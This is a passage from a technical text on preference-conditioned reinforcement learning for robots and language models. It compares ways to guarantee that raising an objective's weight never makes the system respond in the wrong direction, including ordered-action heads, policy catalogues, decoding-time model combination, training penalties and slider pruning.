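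The guarantee holds in every situation, including ones that never came up in training, and for any parameter values that training produces. It still holds if a speed limit removes an action, or if the robot always takes its most likely action and breaks ties by a fixed rule.

A slider with a fixed number of positions doesn't need a monotone network. For each d_k, an ordinary network can output a starting value and one increment for each further position. The head replaces each increment with its exponential, which is always positive, and adds these to the starting value one position at a time. Krasnov and colleagues use the same method to keep their curves rising. With three speeds and eleven positions, the network outputs 22 numbers. This design can represent any strictly rising sequence of differences in each situation, so it loses performance only where a better policy would respond in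 the opposite direction.

Many robot policies draw an action from a normal distribution. If the action is a single number, such as the distance from pedestrians, the designer can make the mean rise with the safety weight and keep the standard deviation independent of it. If the standard deviation also grows with the weight, the robot can become more likely to pass too close. For example, if the mean distance rises from 2 to 2.1 metres but the standard deviation rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the chance of passing within 1.5 metres rises from almost zero to 12%.

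A language model's tokens have no natural order, but the model could use this kind of head to first choose whether to refuse, answer in part or answer in full. The guarantee would cover that choice but not the quality of the text that follows. No published system appears to have used an ordered-action head on preference weights.

The head's guarantee covers actions but not returns. On the unlit stretch of pavement, starting slowly gave a total safety return of 1 and starting fast gave 3. A head that raises the probability of a slow start from 20% to 80% therefore lowers the expected safety return from 2.6 to 1.4, even though it still satisfies its guarantee about speed. More cautious actions are guaranteed to raise the safety return only if the environment is monotone too, meaning that more caution is safer now and also leads to safer situations later.

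### Value networks that are convex in the weights

Convexity, which is a drawback in a policy head, is useful for predicting returns. A designer can give a value network the convex shape of the best achievable score, whose slope in the safety weight is the safety return. One simple form is

V(s, w) = max over k of w·c_k(s)

where an ordinary network computes a list of vectors c_k(s) from the situation s. The vector that attains the maximum is the network's prediction of the return vector. Because V is convex in w, raising the safety weight alone can't lower the predicted safety return in any situation.

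*Monotone, Bi-Lipschitz, and Polyak-Lojasiewicz Networks* (2024) offers another building block, a layer F for which

(x' − x)·(F(x') − F(x)) ≥ μ·|x' − x|²

with μ > 0. If a designer used such a layer to turn weights into predicted returns, raising one weight by d would raise the predicted own return by at least μ·d. That would be a strict guarantee, but it would also make some predictions wrong, because under a weighted sum the best return vector often stays the same over a range of weights.

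Both designs guarantee monotonicity in the predicted returns, but not in the returns the robot actually earns. The value network might predict that the safety return will rise from 5 to 6 while the policy's actual safety return falls from 6 to 5. Even if V is accurate, its slope, which is the predicted safety return, can be inaccurate. If V is within ε of the best achievable score at every weight, the predicted safety return at w is at most 2ε/d above the best policy's safety return at w + d, and at most 2ε/d below the best policy's safety return at w − d. With ε = 0.05 and d = 0.5, this margin is 0.2. The actual return can differ further from the prediction if the robot's policy is not optimal. Neither design appears to have been tried on preference weights in a published system.

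### Choosing from a catalogue of evaluated policies

A developer can guarantee actual returns, apart from measurement error, by letting the weights choose from a fixed catalogue:

1. Train several policies by any method and freeze them.
2. Run each policy often enough to estimate its return vector.
3. When the user sets the weights, select the policy whose estimated return vector has the highest weighted sum, and use it for the whole run.

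The software can compare everything in the catalogue, so its choice is exactly optimal for the estimated returns. By the two-inequality proof, raising one weight alone can't lower the estimated own return. If each estimate is within h of the truth, the actual own return can fall by at most 2h. For example, two policies might both have an estimated safety return of 5, with h = 0.1. If the first actually earns 5.1 and the second 4.9, switching from the first to the second would lower the actual return by 0.2.

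Unlike the earlier bound of (e + e')/d, this bound doesn't grow when the user moves the control in small steps. It also doesn't require any policy to be close to optimal. Errors in the economy estimates may lead to a poor choice, but they can't invalidate the safety guarantee. If the standard deviation of the safety return is 1 and the developer runs each of five policies 1,240 times, all five estimates are within about 0.073 of the truth with 95% confidence. The safety return then can't fall by more than 0.15 between any two settings, including untested ones.

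The catalogue can come from a single preference-conditioned network, because the network follows a fixed policy for each weight vector it receives. The developer enters eleven weight vectors and measures the returns for each. The software then selects which of the eleven to enter for each user setting. If a robot's control works in reverse, the software would enter a safety weight of 0.8 when the user sets 0.2, which corrects the direction without retraining.

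The guarantee covers average returns in conditions like those in the evaluation. To protect people on narrow streets, the developer has to estimate the returns on those streets separately and let the software choose a policy for each type of street before the run starts.

Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026) build small catalogues of language models in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*. Their algorithm, PALM, starts with a grid of weight vectors and trains a new policy only where it can't yet show that an existing one is good enough. To check this, it bounds the best possible score, partly by using the fact that this score is convex in the weights. For instance, the delivery robot's best score is 7.6 at safety weights of both 0.2 and 0.8, so by convexity it can't exceed 7.6 at 0.5. The fast and slow behaviours score only 5.5 there, so a better one may exist, and PALM would train another policy.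 Finally, PALM removes redundant policies.

On a task with four rewards, the grid had 14,911 weight vectors, but PALM trained only 11 or 12 policies and kept five. Kim and colleagues prove a bound on how far the best policy in the catalogue can fall short of the best possible score at any weight vector. They didn't test whether each reward rises with its own weight.

The developer's score can include a penalty for departing from the reference model, but with normalised weights this penalty can break the monotonicity guarantee. To avoid this, the developer can train with the penalty and leave it out when the software selects a policy.

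Best-of-N sampling can do the same for individual responses, provided the language model writes the candidates without receiving the weights and the software picks the candidate with the highest weighted sum of rewards. For any given set of candidates, raising the helpfulness weight alone can't lower the helpfulness score of the chosen response. The guarantee holds for each prompt because the candidates don't depend on the weights. The method takes more computing time to generate the extra candidates, and it can only choose from responses the model writes.

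### Switching policies during a run

A robot that keeps one policy for a whole run may reach a position from which another would do better. With generalised policy improvement, the robot instead compares all the policies in every situation and takes the action that scores best, assuming it will follow one of them from then on. If the value estimates are exact, this scores at least as well as any single policy. But the resulting behaviour is not in the catalogue, so the monotonicity guarantee no longer applies.

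Suppose policy A goes through the park and then takes the cycle track, returning 2 for safety and 6 for economy. Policy B takes the high street, returning 4 for each, but would take the footpath if it started from the park. Going through the park and then along the footpath returns 6 for safety and 5 for economy. The economy weight is 1.

At a safety weight of 0.8, A scores 7.6 and B scores 7.2, so the robot enters the park. There it compares the policies again and switches to the footpath, which raises its safety return to 6. At a safety weight of 1.2, B scores 8.8 and A scores 8.4, so the robot takes the high street and its safety return is 4. Raising the safety weight therefore lowers the safety return from 6 to 4. If the robot had kept its initial policy in each case, the return would have risen from 2 to 4.

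### Generating a policy from the weights

A catalogue offers only a limited number of behaviours. A hypernetwork takes the weights as input and generates the parameters of a second network, so it can produce a different policy for every weight vector. *Learning the Pareto Front with Hypernetworks* (Navon, Shamsian and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to problems with several objectives.

Shu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control*, adapted it to simulated robots. They note that an earlier method stored more than 1,000 policies for one task with three objectives. Their hypernetwork instead turns each weight vector into ten numbers and calculates all the policy's parameters from those. Hypernetworks can be unstable in training, so Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*,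 average the generated parameters with those of an ordinary policy network that doesn't depend on the weight vector.

None of these three methods guarantees monotonicity. Forcing the generated parameters to increase with the weights wouldn't help, because raising a parameter has no fixed effect on behaviour. Navon and colleagues show that, under a technical condition, the best parameters change smoothly with the weights near a given weight vector, but a smooth change can still go in the wrong direction. They also point out that training can converge to a point where the generated networks aren't locally optimal, although they didn't find this a problem in practice.

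A developer can still use a hypernetwork to produce candidates for a catalogue. The hypernetwork could generate a few hundred policies, and the developer would measure them and keep the most useful. The catalogue guarantee would then apply, but the range of policies would no longer be continuous.

### Combining language models at decoding time

For language models, a developer can keep a continuous range by training one model per reward and combining them when a user asks a question, because the tilting formula has a separate factor for each reward. If π0 is the reference model and πi is the model trained on reward i, the best policy for weights w is proportional to

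π0(y) · Πi (πi(y)/π0(y))^wi

This combination has the same guarantee as the formula, for every prompt, when it is applied to whole responses. But that requires adding up the probabilities of every possible response, which nobody can do. In practice, methods such as MOD, which Kim and colleagues use in some of their experiments, combine the models' predictions one token at a time, and the guarantee then fails.

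Suppose the reference model begins an answer with "Yes" or "No" equally often. Every "No" answer scores 1 for helpfulness. One "Yes" answer in a thousand scores 10, and the rest score 0. With b = 1, a model trained on helpfulness starts with "Yes" 89% of the time, because nearly all of its "Yes" answers score 10. At a helpfulness weight of 0.2, the token-by-token combination raises the probability of "Yes" from 50% to 61%, but only 0.7% of those "Yes" answers score 10. Expected helpfulness falls from the reference model's 0.51 to 0.44. Applying the formula to whole responses would raise it to 0.58.

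The control can also have almost no effect over part of its range. Kim and colleagues asked a model with two combined objectives whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun. Its response at equal weights was nearly identical to its response with all the weight on the second objective.

*MATO* (2026) changes the weights while the model is writing. It raises the weights of objectives the response has neglected so far and lowers those of dominant ones, but keeps all the weights close to the user's original choice. If a user raises the helpfulness weight and the first sentences become more helpful, the method may lower that weight for the rest of the response. This may produce a better balance, but the guarantees for fixed weights no longer apply.

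### Penalising violations during training

A developer can leave the network's design unchanged and add a penalty to the training objective whenever the system responds in the wrong direction. For the action promise, the penalty can apply to any logit difference that falls as the safety weight rises. Training applies the penalty only at sampled inputs, so such methods don't reliably enforce monotonicity on unfamiliar inputs, as Sartor and colleagues point out. Nolte and colleagues describe a stricter procedure that increases the penalty until a solver can prove that the network is monotone, but the proof can require too much computation for large networks.

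A penalty on returns is harder to design. Suppose the developer runs the robot at safety weights of 0.5 and 0.7 and penalises any fall in the safety return from 0.5 to 0.7. Training can remove the fall by making the robot less safe at 0.5. To avoid this, the developer can treat the return at 0.5 as fixed when calculating the update, so that only the behaviour at 0.7 changes.

Noise also creates false violations. If two settings have equal true returns, the standard deviation is 1 and each average comes from 32 runs, the measured fall averages 0.1 when rises count as zero. Training would then push the two settings apart for no reason.

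A better target for the penalty is the shortfall from the revealed-preference test, since a system without shortfalls satisfies the return promise. If the behaviour at 0.7 scores higher than the current behaviour at 0.5 under the weights for 0.5, the penalty applies to the 0.5 setting. Removing the shortfall improves the robot's weighted score at that setting, so the penalty doesn't conflict with the main objective.

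The closest published method is He and colleagues' penalty for missing the requested weights, which depends on distance but not direction. The penalty is zero while the mean squared distance stays below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.01 and the second reward always matches its weight exactly. The first reward's average could then fall from 0.54 to 0.36 as its weight rises from 0.4 to 0.5, without any penalty.

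Kriuk's limit on cost also applies to penalties of any strength, as long as a policy that ignores the weights incurs no penalty. Penalties on decreases in the return or in logit differences meet this condition. The penalty in He et al. doesn't, because one fixed behaviour can't be close to every requested weight vector.

### Removing slider positions

Sometimes the easiest repair is to remove the positions that cause the reversals. Suppose five slider positions have measured safety returns of 2.0, 2.6, 2.4, 3.1 and 3.0. The developer goes through them in order and keeps each one that exceeds the highest so far, which leaves the first, second and fourth. If each measurement is within 0.1 of the truth, any two positions whose measurements differ by more than 0.2 are certain to be in the right order. The kept positions differ by at least 0.5, so each step up the shortened slider makes the robot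 safer.

This rule can remove too much if an early position has an unusually high return. With returns of 2.0, 3.0, 2.4, 2.6, 2.8 and 3.1, it keeps only the first, second and last positions. Removing just the second leaves five with rising returns, so the developer should keep the longest sequence with rising returns. The remaining positions are more likely to have had lucky measurements, so they need a second test with new runs.

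Pruning keeps only one objective monotonic, along one path through weight space. A separate control for comfort needs its own measurements, and the safety slider needs new ones if the user changes the balance between economy and comfort.

### Comparing and combining the methods

| Method | What can't move the wrong way | Where the guarantee holds | Main cost | Tried on preference weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
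| Ordered-action head | Action probabilities | Every situation and weight | Can't respond in the opposite direction where that would be better | No |
| Convex value network | Predicted own return | Every situation and weight | Predictions may differ from actual returns | No |
| Catalogue | Average own return, within 2h | Every weight, in conditions like those of the evaluation | Limited number of behaviours | By Kim and colleagues, without a test of monotonicity |
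| Token-by-token combination | Nothing over a whole response | Nowhere | Running several models at once | Yes |
| Training penalty | Nothing | Nowhere, though violations may become rarer | Extra runs and tuning | A related penalty by He and colleagues |
| Pruned slider | Average own return, within 2h | Kept positions on one path | Fewer positions | No |

A developer can combine three of these methods to keep both the promise about actions and the promise about returns. The developer first trains a network with an ordered-action head and measures its returns at several positions of the safety input, with the other inputs fixed. The developer then prunes positions until the measured safety return rises from each remaining position to the next, and lets the software choose among those by their weighted scores.

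Suppose the remaining positions return 2.0, 2.6 and 3.1 for safety and 6, 5.5 and 4.5 for economy. With an economy weight of 1, the software selects the first position up to a safety weight of about 0.83, the second between 0.83 and 2, and the third above 2. Raising the safety weight never lowers the measured safety return of the selected position. Because that return rises along the slider, the software never moves to a lower position. The head therefore shifts the robot's actions towards caution in every situation, and the average safety return can't fall by more than 2h.
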